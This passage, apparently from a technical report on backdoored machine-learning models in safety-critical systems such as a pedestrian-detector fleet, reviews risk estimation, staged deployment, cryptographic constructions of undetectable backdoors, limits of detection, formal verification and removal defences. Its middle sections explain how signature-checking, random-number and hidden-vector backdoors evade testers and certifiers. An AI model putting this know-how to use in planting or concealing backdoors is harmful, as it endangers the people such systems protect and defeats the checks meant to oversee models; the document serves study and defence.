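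Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, makes the same point with airliners. Suppose 90% of newly certified models have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% have 10⁻². A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 10⁻³ per flight, nearly all of it from the bad models. Strigini has honest mistakes in mind. Safe operation under strict monitoring gradually reduces the risk from those mistakes, but not the risk from a dormant backdoor.

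He also recommends backup claims, which limit the damage if the main claim is false. For instance, if a separate emergency brake stopped the vehicle in 99 of every 100 cases where the backdoored detector missed someone, the 10⁻⁷ would fall to 10⁻⁹. A backup claim matters less for ordinary faults as safe operation accumulates, but it remains as useful against a backdoor.

### Where a value for b could come from

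For ordinary faults, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar, similarly verified systems that proved free of safety faults after long use. The equivalent for backdoors would be a count of models that experts had examined. By the same reasoning as the 3/p rule, finding no backdoors in 3,000 comparable models would support a b below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, provided the examination never missed one. If it missed half of them, the experts would need to examine 6,000 models. The count would also understate the risk if a fleet's detector is a more attractive target than a typical model in a public repository, which it may be.

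Without such a count, b has to be a judgement. Salako and Muhammad describe formal methods for turning expert opinion into probabilities. American nuclear risk studies have used these methods where data were lacking. Salako and Muhammad recommend checking whether the conclusion changes across the range of values experts can defend. For the fleet, the expected rate under attack falls below the limit for ordinary failures only if b is under about 1 in 9,000. The company can then ask whether its evidence about the supplier, including any scans of the model and records of its training, supports a figure that low.

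By the time the company tests the detector, the supplier has either planted a backdoor or not, so b describes the company's ignorance of a fact, just as a prior for ordinary faults does. This weakens the objection, which some assessors may raise, that a probability for somebody's malice is an invented number. Leaving b out of the calculation amounts to setting it to zero, which is the most optimistic value.

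The objection is much stronger for the rate at which somebody will show the pattern. That person can respond to what the company does, for example by waiting until it stops looking, so past behaviour is a poor guide. It is better to treat this rate as a stated assumption and repeat the calculation for several values. Showing the pattern ten times as often would raise the expected failure rate tenfold.

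### Building confidence by staged deployment

Companies often start with a few vehicles and use their clean record to justify adding more, which engineers call bootstrapping. Bishop and colleagues calculated how quickly a fleet can grow without exceeding a chosen risk. With about 92% prior confidence that the system is free of faults, a clean run supports 95% confidence in five times as much further operation. A fleet of fixed size that has run safely for two months can therefore run for another ten. A growing fleet reaches that amount of operation sooner. For example, if five vehicles run for two years and the company then adds ten a month, the 95% confidence covers only the next ten months.

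Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, rejects this approach. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that bootstrapping from test miles exposes other road users to undue risk, and that adding a claim that the system is "probably perfect" doesn't solve the problem. He makes the same objection to releasing software updates in stages. In the mailing-list exchange with Jones, he added that every update may invalidate earlier experience.

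Bishop and colleagues concede much of this. They assume in their formulas that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, and a single mishap wipes out the accumulated confidence. For cars on public roads, they recommend the method only for a short early period. They argue in its defence that companies already deploy in stages, and that the calculation at least shows the risk of each stage and how much of the confidence was there at the start. An assessor who shows that an update did not make the vehicle less safe could also count the miles driven before it.

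Koopman would build confidence step by step from the safety case instead of from miles driven. In a related proposal, summarised by AutoSens, he bases the first deployment on a practicable amount of testing, engineering rigour and safety culture, then uses operational feedback to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Both sides therefore rely heavily on evidence collected before the first public mile. They disagree about how much risk a company may impose on the public while it collects the rest.

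Staged deployment limits the harm a backdoor can do at first, because a small fleet meets fewer pedestrians. The expected rate under attack is one missed pedestrian every ten years at a million miles a year, and ten every year at 100 million. But an attacker who wants to do the most damage will wait until the fleet has grown.

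## Mathematical proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable

Road tests miss a rare trigger because they sample ordinary driving. A tester can also search for the trigger by choosing inputs cleverly or studying the weights. Cryptographers have proved that, for some backdoors, neither approach works unless the tester can solve mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time.

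*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes the bank's accuracy test on applications withheld from training. But the company has a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The company can sell this service to people the bank would have turned down.

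### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. The normal one, Train, takes data and returns a model that outputs yes or no. The malicious one, Backdoor, takes the same data and returns a model together with a key. Anyone with the key can run a third procedure, Activate, which changes any input slightly so that the backdoored model's output flips.

Now imagine that somebody runs either Train or Backdoor in secret and hands the resulting model to a tester, who raises an alarm if it seems to be backdoored. The tester's advantage is

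|P(alarm, given a backdoored model) − P(alarm, given an honest model)|.

A tester who guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that, as n grows, the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n.

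Black-box undetectability covers only testers with black-box access. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it also covers testers who can read the weights.

A backdoored model that meets either definition must be about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise a tester could tell the two apart by measuring accuracy. Both definitions also depend on what an honest model looks like, so a backdoor that is undetectable among models trained by one method can be obvious among models trained by another.

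Goldwasser and colleagues define a separate property called non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones. The invented fleet's backdoor lacks this property because its trigger is a pattern printed on a poster, which anyone can photograph and reprint.

### A backdoor that checks a signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The signer uses a secret signing key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone can use the matching public verification key to check that the signature is valid for that message. Without the signing key, it is infeasible to produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

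The attacker adds a second part to any finished classifier, which runs alongside it. This part reads most of the input as a message and the rest, such as the lowest-order digits, as a signature. If the signature is valid, the added part gives whatever answer the attacker wants; otherwise, the original classifier's answer stands. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the message and writes the signature into the digits set aside for it.

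The original and backdoored models disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who finds an input on which they disagree, without having the signing key, has therefore forged a signature. If forging signatures is infeasible, then finding such an input is too, even if the tester has the original model to compare against and no matter how the tester chooses inputs.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. With a typical modern scheme, a forger would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take a simulator about 10²⁵ years at a million attempts a second.

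A tester who can read the weights may notice the added signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, although they showed that some signature checks fit in a four-layer network, so the check need not make a deep network deeper. Even a tester who finds the check can't work out an input that passes it. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, also checked for a valid signature before it ran a command.

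This kind of trigger works better in a loan application than on a street, because the signature has to match the rest of the input and a person at the kerb can't control every pixel that a camera records. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would let the trigger survive small disturbances. An attacker could also print a short message and its signature together on a poster, like a QR code, but anyone could then copy the poster. The network would also have to read the code reliably from a distance and at an angle, which the proof doesn't cover.

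### Tampering only with the random numbers

For the white-box construction, the attacker runs the honest training algorithm on honest data and interferes only with the random numbers. The proof applies to a simple kind of network called Random Fourier Features, which has one hidden layer. Training begins by drawing a random vector gᵢ and a random offset bᵢ for each hidden unit, and these never change. Given an input x, the unit computes

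cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by the matching number in gᵢ. Training then chooses a weight for each unit. The model adds up the weighted cosines and answers yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative.

The attacker picks a secret vector and draws the random numbers so that adding this vector to any input moves every cosine by almost exactly half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, a cosine is 0.81 at 0.1 of a cycle and −0.81 at 0.6. Since every term in the total changes sign, so does the total, and the model gives the opposite answer.

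A tester who could tell the attacker's random numbers from honest ones could also solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. The solver receives many random vectors, each paired with a number between 0 and 1, and must decide whether the numbers are random or were calculated from the vectors by a secret rule. The rule measures each vector along a hidden direction, scales the result, adds a small error and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If the rule added no error and kept the whole-number part, the solver would only need to solve ordinary linear equations.

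Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that this problem is as hard as finding fairly short vectors in an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Nobody has found an efficient way to do that, even with a quantum computer.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The attacker draws the random weights so that they vary slightly more along a secret direction involving only a few of the input's numbers. Changing the input along that direction raises the network's output. Finding the direction is a case of Sparse PCA, the search for a pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem, in which someone secretly makes one group in a random network of acquaintances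 all know each other, and the solver must find that group.

A very small change to the input can trigger the cosine backdoor. For an image with d pixels, the size of the change need only be d^ε, where ε can be any positive number. With 1.44 million pixels and ε at 0.1, that is about 4. The general theory of adversarial examples predicts that a change of around 1,200, the square root of d, is enough to fool a classifier without a backdoor. Both figures ignore constant factors, which could be large.

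A buyer might demand mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but the attack would survive this check unless the buyer also controlled the source of the random numbers. The cosine backdoor is easy to copy, however. Its key is the difference between an original input and its altered version, so an investigator with one such pair could calculate the key and trigger the backdoor at will. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in an ordinary training method could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

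### The consequence for certifying robustness

A classifier is robust if no small change to an input changes its output, and a buyer might ask for a certificate of robustness as protection against hidden triggers. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for that method. For a backdoored classifier, every input has a nearby input that it misclassifies. If an efficient certifier approves 95% of the honestly trained classifiers, it must also approve almost exactly 95% of the backdoored ones, because otherwise the difference in approval rates would reveal the backdoor. Every certificate it gives a backdoored classifier is false. An efficient certifier that never issues false certificates must therefore reject nearly all the honestly trained classifiers too.

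This applies to any classifier if the certifier has only black-box access, since an attacker can add the signature check to any classifier. If the certifier can read the weights, the argument works only if there is a training method that is both robust and vulnerable to a white-box undetectable backdoor. The cosine networks looked like an example, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their backdoor works even when the trainer chooses the output weights for robustness.

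However, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a weakness in the backdoored cosine network that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The same attack must also work on honest cosine networks, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. So the honest networks aren't robust to input changes of that size either, and a certifier would be right to reject them. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no real advantage over an attacker without the key.

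### A hidden vector in the first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that gives its owner an advantage and works in networks with many layers. The first layer must be an m-by-n table of random numbers that compresses an input of n numbers into m. Training does not change this layer. The honest trainer draws each entry independently from a normal distribution.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector z, with n entries that are each +1 or −1. The trainer then draws each row a of the table A at random, subject to |⟨a, z⟩| being almost zero, at most about √n × 2^(−n/m). In an honest table, |⟨a, z⟩| would typically be about √n. Since Az is almost zero, A(x + z) = Ax + Az is almost the same as Ax for every input x. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same numbers for x and x + z, and produce nearly the same output.

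The condition barely changes what the table looks like, because an honest table usually has vectors like z too. There are 2ⁿ possible vectors, and each has roughly a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving results this small in all m rows, so at least a few probably do. The dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing one of them.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the difference between honest and backdoored models by total variation distance, the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart, even with unlimited computing power. They prove that for a layer compressing n inputs to m outputs, this distance is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, that is about 0.1. If the limit were exactly 0.1, a test that passes 95% of honest models would have to pass at least 85% of backdoored ones. If the fleet's detector had such a layer, passing the test would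 lower the company's estimate of the chance of a backdoor only from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.9 in 1,000.

The limit is nearly exact, because a simple test comes close to it. The tester squares every entry in the table and adds up the results. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest table and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but it typically varies by about 1,400 from one table to the next. Given one table that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, a tester using this total would be right about 51% of the time. If a supplier planted a separate backdoor in each of a thousand models, a tester could average the totals and probably notice the shortfall.

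The backdoor's strength is the smallest difference in output that an outsider can efficiently produce from two different inputs, divided by the smallest difference that the owner can produce. Any strength above 1 gives the owner an advantage. The proof guarantees a strength of roughly 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β), where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The table sets β to 1, its best value for the attacker, and ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

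| Inputs (n) | Outputs of first layer (m) | Limit on any test's advantage | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.22 | 470 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

The guarantee is very strong when the first layer compresses heavily, but worthless when it compresses only tenfold. The last row has the dimensions of a demonstration network that Bogdanov and colleagues built using small greyscale pictures of clothes. Their backdoor worked, but they did not calculate how detectable it was at that size.

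In separate experiments on a single layer with 100 inputs, the researchers made Az hundreds of millions of times smaller than three search algorithms could without knowing z. The formula guarantees a strength of only about 30 for the most heavily compressed of these layers. The researchers got the extra strength by making Az much smaller than the proof allows, and honest tables are then no longer statistically close to backdoored ones. The backdoored rows passed a standard normality test, and the researchers think no efficient test may be able to find the difference, but they haven't proved it.

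### What it means for a recognition system

The 2022 backdoors make a network give different answers to similar inputs, whereas Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor makes it map distant inputs close together. To demonstrate this, they added a scaled-up version of the hidden vector to a picture of an ankle boot. The result looked different to a person, but the network mapped it closer to the original than it mapped two ordinary pictures of boots to each other.

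A face-recognition system typically turns each photograph into a list of numbers and accepts a visitor whose list is close enough to a stored one. If the system had this backdoor, the backdoor's owner could alter an enrolled person's photograph a great deal and the system would still accept it. A program that checks for tampering by comparing such lists would also miss the alteration. But this backdoor doesn't let its owner make two arbitrary people match, because the difference between their photographs would have to be a multiple of the hidden vector. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that makes two chosen people indistinguishable to a trained face-recognition network by changing its last layer, but the attack comes with no proof that testers can't detect it.

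The backdoor also wouldn't directly hide a pedestrian, because a detector that finds one in the original picture would still find one after the owner adds the hidden vector. The fleet's attacker needs a small change to the scene to cause a large change in the output.

### Larger networks and modern image classifiers

Bogdanov and colleagues also review attempts to extend the 2022 proofs to more realistic networks. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) planted white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. This turns a black-box guarantee into a white-box one.

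Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use. The honest models in this proof must also contain obfuscated programs, or the backdoored ones would stand out. A buyer who found an obfuscated program inside a pedestrian detector would have good reason to question the supplier, whether or not it concealed a backdoor.

Two papers from May 2026 deal with image classifiers closer to those in use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues add a backdoor to an already trained classifier. They prove that no efficient test can detect the backdoor, assuming that Sparse PCA is hard, and support this with extensive experiments. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues plant a backdoor in a modern classifier's internal representation of an image. They report that it survived several defences applied after training,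 but they measured this only for particular defences, so a new one might still defeat it.

### How far the proofs reach

The signature proof is nearly as general as possible for a buyer with only black-box access. It applies to any classifier and shows that no efficient way of choosing test inputs will reveal the backdoor. If the supplier withholds the weights, the buyer therefore has to trust the supplier, because testing cannot rule out a backdoor.

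It is less clear that a backdoor can be hidden from a buyer who has the weights. The 2022 white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer whose random part stays fixed during training, whereas engineers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues present these constructions as a proof of concept and leave open whether such backdoors can survive further training. Bogdanov and colleagues allow many layers, but those after the first can't compress their input or distort distances too much. This excludes ordinary classifiers, which end by reducing their input to a few categories, and probably a pedestrian detector too.

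The proofs also assume an attacker who controls the training process, or at least its random numbers. Someone who only adds altered images to a public dataset has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted this way probably can't be white-box undetectable, because statistical methods can often detect the traces left by poisoned data. So a scanner that fails against the cosine backdoor could still catch a supplier who used cruder methods. Removing a backdoor is also a separate mathematical problem from detecting it, so an undetectable backdoor may still be removable.

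Most of the results are asymptotic, so they describe what happens as n grows without limit. They don't give the n at which a backdoor in a real network becomes undetectable, and an asymptotic result may matter only at sizes far beyond practical use. In October 2026, for example, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A backdoor proof could be just as remote from practice, although the signature construction is not, because signature schemes have worked at practical sizes for decades.

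### Whether recent advances in cryptography weaken the proofs

Nobody has proved that the problems behind these backdoors are hard, and AI systems made progress on related problems in late 2026. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices, whose points follow extra algebraic rules. Cryptographers use these lattices because they make encryption faster (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The algorithm beats earlier attacks only when the structure is far larger than in any system in use.

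The backdoor proofs rely on unstructured lattices, which don't have to follow such rules. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure. The November attack therefore does not break the lattice assumptions behind the backdoor proofs.

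Another line of attack does extend to unstructured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), a derivation that the cryptographer Smart prompted ChatGPT to write, uses the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to speed up attacks on lattice problems. But the improvement is slight. The running time still grows much faster than any polynomial in the problem's size, and the main backdoor proofs assume only that no attack runs in polynomial time. The derivation also gives no practical attack, because the speed-up begins only at astronomical problem sizes.

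On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, several of which use structured lattices. A practical method for solving problems on arbitrary lattices would probably threaten those standards too, so the announcement gives no reason to doubt the lattice assumptions. If one of the weaknesses breaks a particular signature scheme, an attacker could build the signature backdoor with a different one, since the construction works with essentially any scheme. Neither the joint announcement nor CIRG's assessment mentions Sparse PCA or planted clique, the problems behind the ReLU backdoor.

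If somebody found an efficient way to solve the lattice problems, testers could detect the cosine backdoor. They still couldn't reliably detect Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, because the limit of about √(m/n) applies to every test, however powerful. Its owner would no longer be the only person able to use it, since others could also find vectors like z. But finding such a vector wouldn't prove that anybody had planted a backdoor, because honestly trained networks have them too.

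## Mathematical proofs of what can be detected, verified or removed

The proofs of undetectability apply to a tester who has only the model. A defender may have an easier task. For example, they may only need to judge whether one particular input is suspicious, or they may know what kind of trigger to expect. They may also be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one.

### Judging one input at a time

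*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models the task of judging a single input as a game between an attacker and a defender.

1. The attacker chooses an honest function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, by drawing one input from that distribution.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger, but differs from the honest one on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
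4. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

Both functions must come from a class fixed in advance, such as decision trees of a certain size. The class is defendable if some defender can win almost every time.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by learning a new function from the original function's answers on a sample of ordinary inputs, then using it to predict the answer on the suspect input. They repeat this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the original function's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

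How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is above c" have a VC dimension of 1, because a suitable c gives either answer for any single number, but no c gives yes for 3 and no for 5. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of error is the VC dimension times ε, up to a constant factor. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of 10⁻⁹, that is around one in a million. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to catch, because the altered answers are less likely to get into the defender's samples, whereas in road testing a rarer trigger is harder to catch.

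This defence can take exponentially long to run, but it is fast if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can learn any function in it from examples in a reasonable time. Decision trees have a defence that needs even less computation when every input is equally likely. A tree reaches each answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, so an answer that takes 40 questions applies to only one input in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a million million. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, an ordinary input has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of needing 40 or more questions. The defender counts the questions and flags any input that needs too many.

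If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no fast defence against backdoors works for general circuits, which can carry out any computation of reasonable size. In the proof, the attacker starts with a program whose outputs look random, so its outputs on other inputs don't reveal what its output on the trigger should be. The attacker then flips the output on the trigger and obfuscates the program to hide the change. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no fast defence can work for every network either, although one might still work for networks produced by ordinary training.

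The defender's successes also depend on the trigger being chosen at random after the attacker has committed to the honest function, a rule that a real supplier doesn't have to follow. Without this rule, the attacker could choose two functions whose roles are interchangeable, and the defender could not tell which was the honest one.

### Detecting an attack of unknown kind

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider a detector that must decide whether an attacker has replaced part of the training data with poisoned examples. To find the limits of detection, they give the detector the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than a buyer would normally have. They don't give it the distribution of the poisoned examples.

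If the number of possible inputs is infinite, every such detector provably does no better than guessing for some combination of clean data and attack. If the number is finite, a detector that works against every attack needs a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of that number. The table gives the minimum training set size for a 10% error rate when clean and poisoned data may overlap by one part in a thousand.

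| Data | Possible inputs | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flower measurements | 10⁶ | 10 |
| Heart disease records | 10¹³ | 100,000 |
| Small greyscale pictures of digits | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10⁹⁴² |
| Photographs of US road signs | 10⁷³⁹⁸¹¹ | 10³⁶⁹⁹⁰⁴ |

These worst-case figures allow for clean data that looks nothing like real photographs. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific settings. If the distributions of both the clean and the poisoned examples are known, detection only requires choosing between two known alternatives, which is a standard statistical problem. A buyer should therefore ask which attacks a scanner is designed to detect, since no scanner can cover them all.

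An attacker who can only poison data is also limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn it too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

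However, the defender needs examples of the trigger and may not get any until someone has used the backdoor. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights or controls the random numbers used in training.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification tries to prove that a network's output has a given property for every input in a region, instead of testing a sample of inputs. The user specifies the region and the property, and a program attempts the proof. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang) defines the most common property, local robustness, as the network giving the correct label for every input within a fixed distance of one test image. The survey excludes poisoning attacks.

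A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. Many verifiers save time by calculating only a range for each unit's output, one layer at a time. These ranges can be wider than necessary, so the verifiers are sound but sometimes fail to prove a true property.

A small invented network shows how a backdoor can survive a correct proof. It has three inputs between 0 and 1. The first, p, measures how much the scene looks like a pedestrian, and s and t are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels in a corner. The network calculates

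score = p − 2 × max(0, s − t − 0.5)

and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. In the test images, s is never much brighter than t, so the second term is zero.

If each input may change by up to 0.1, then in the first test image below p is at least 0.8, s is at most 0.6 and t is at least 0.3. Therefore s − t − 0.5 is at most −0.2, so the second term stays at zero and the score can't fall below 0.8. This is a complete proof of robustness for this image, and the same steps work for the other two.

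| Test image | p | s | t | Score after any change up to 0.1 | Score with s = 1 and t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in daylight | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Pedestrian at dusk | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Empty road | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 to 0.2 | −0.9 |

In the last column, somebody has put a white pixel next to a black one. This patch lowers the score to p − 1, so the network misses every pedestrian. The robustness proofs are still correct, because the patch changes the pixels by more than 0.1. The verifier would have found the failure immediately if the user had it check every possible value of s and t, but the user would have needed to know which pixels to check.

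### Proving that no small patch works

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, check every position where a 3-by-3-pixel patch could go on 28-by-28-pixel images of digits. At each position, their program lets the nine covered pixels take any value and works out the conditions a patch must meet to make the network give a chosen wrong label. If no single patch can do this for every image in a set, the program declares the set safe.

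They tried this on 51 networks with ten target labels each, using up to 100 images per test, and proved safety in 455 of the 510 cases. Most of the networks had three to five hidden layers with 10 to 50 units in each. The widest had three layers of 1,024 units, and verifying it took about four hours per label.

This proof rules out only a patch that fools the model on every image in the set. The triggers in the 2017 stop-sign experiment worked 90 to 94% of the time. A backdoor with that success rate would almost certainly fail on at least one image in a set of this size, so the proof would not exclude it.

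Pham and Sun therefore added a statistical step. If a patch works on 90% of images, it works on all five images in a random set about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so at most 41% of such sets can be safe. If the program proves clearly more than 41% of the sets safe, there is probably no such patch. They tested six small networks this way and ruled out a 90%-effective patch for all ten labels in three of them and for nine labels in a fourth. The conclusion is no longer a proof about every image, and it depends on the test images being representative.

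The program can also search for a working patch. Pham and Sun planted backdoors in 45 networks, and the program recovered the trigger in all 33 where the backdoor worked at least 80% of the time. But it also found 80%-effective patches for two labels in a network that nobody had backdoored, so finding a patch doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

Later researchers have worked on a related problem, in which a single small change fools the network when added to many different images. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) verifies networks against such changes on small pictures of digits and objects, and *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) trains networks to resist them. Both limit the size of the change, so a bold printed patch could fall outside their guarantees. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey,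 calls rigorous proofs for very large models a grand challenge and suggests proving properties of separate blocks and combining them.

### Listing the triggers and paying for the proof

A proof of this kind covers only triggers described in advance. Pham and Sun can cover an oddly shaped patch by verifying a larger square that contains it, though this makes the verifier more likely to return no verdict. They have no general way to handle triggers that depend on the image, such as a reflection in a window. For the invented fleet, the verifier would need a mathematical description of how the printed pattern looks from every distance and angle and in every light.

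Running time is the other obstacle. By Pham and Sun's formula, doubling the number of units in the widest layer multiplies the running time by eight, and doubling the number of layers multiplies it by four. The time also grows with the number of patch positions. A 3-by-3 patch fits into a 28-by-28 picture in 676 positions, but into a camera image of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels in about 1.4 million. A run that takes four hours on the small picture would take almost a year on the camera image, even if nothing else grew.

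Faster software may not remove the difficulty of ruling out triggers. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that deciding whether a patch trigger exists is harder in the worst case than certifying robustness, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Certifying robustness means checking all inputs in a region, while deciding whether a trigger exists also requires searching for a patch that works on all inputs. Wurm shows that no method can replace that search with a manageable number of robustness checks. The result applies when each pixel of the patch takes one of a fixed list of values, as in a digital image, and particular networks may still be easy to check.

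A proof about a network's equations may also not hold for the software that runs it, because computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrates backdoors that respond to features of the computing environment, such as numerical precision, regardless of the input. The demonstration backdoors are easy to spot because they have very large weights, but a verifier that ignores rounding could miss them. A company should therefore verify the network using the same arithmetic as its vehicles.

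### Adding noise and training further

A defender can also try to disable any backdoor that might be present. Randomized smoothing, for example, runs the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and takes the most common answer. The noise is meant to destroy the trigger while leaving the rest of the input recognisable.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version of this defence that works if the defender knows how much a trigger can change an input and adds slightly more noise than that. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. In the small network above, noise of up to 0.1 on each input never corrects the output for the patched pedestrian in daylight, whose score stays at or below 0.4. Enough noise to stop a large trigger may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

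Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* why smoothing works better against adversarial examples than against backdoors. Smoothing relies on the model being right about most inputs close to the one it is given. An attacker who controls training can make the model wrong about all of those nearby inputs, and if they are rare enough, the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

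A buyer might instead train the model a little more on trusted data, hoping that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, will damage the backdoor. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can build the signature backdoor to survive this. The proof applies to a specially constructed network, so experiments are needed to find out how well ordinary backdoors survive retraining.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

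The 2024 paper compares its approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. It builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers on a clock face with n hours, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes errors very rare, even if the program always gives the wrong answer when given x and y directly.

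Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a number. Suppose the correct rule is y = 3x, but a backdoor makes the model answer 0 at x = 4. The defender queries the model at x = 1 and x = 2 instead, gets 3 and 6, and extends the line to 12 at x = 4. When there are many input variables, the defender chooses two random points on a line through the input of interest, so that each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input. The attacker can't corrupt many ordinary inputs without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy, so most of the answers are good. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates.

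Small errors grow when the line is extended. If the answers at 1 and 2 may each be off by 0.1, the result at 4 may be off by 0.5. In the basic method, the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. The method also guarantees only the removal of nearly all of the attacker's influence over the answer, which may still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the attacker.

The method needs no assumption about the supplier. The buyer must know something about the task and must check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of labelled examples. The line method requires the correct answers to be close to a linear function and the inputs to be spread evenly over a known region. The paper gives similar methods for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees.

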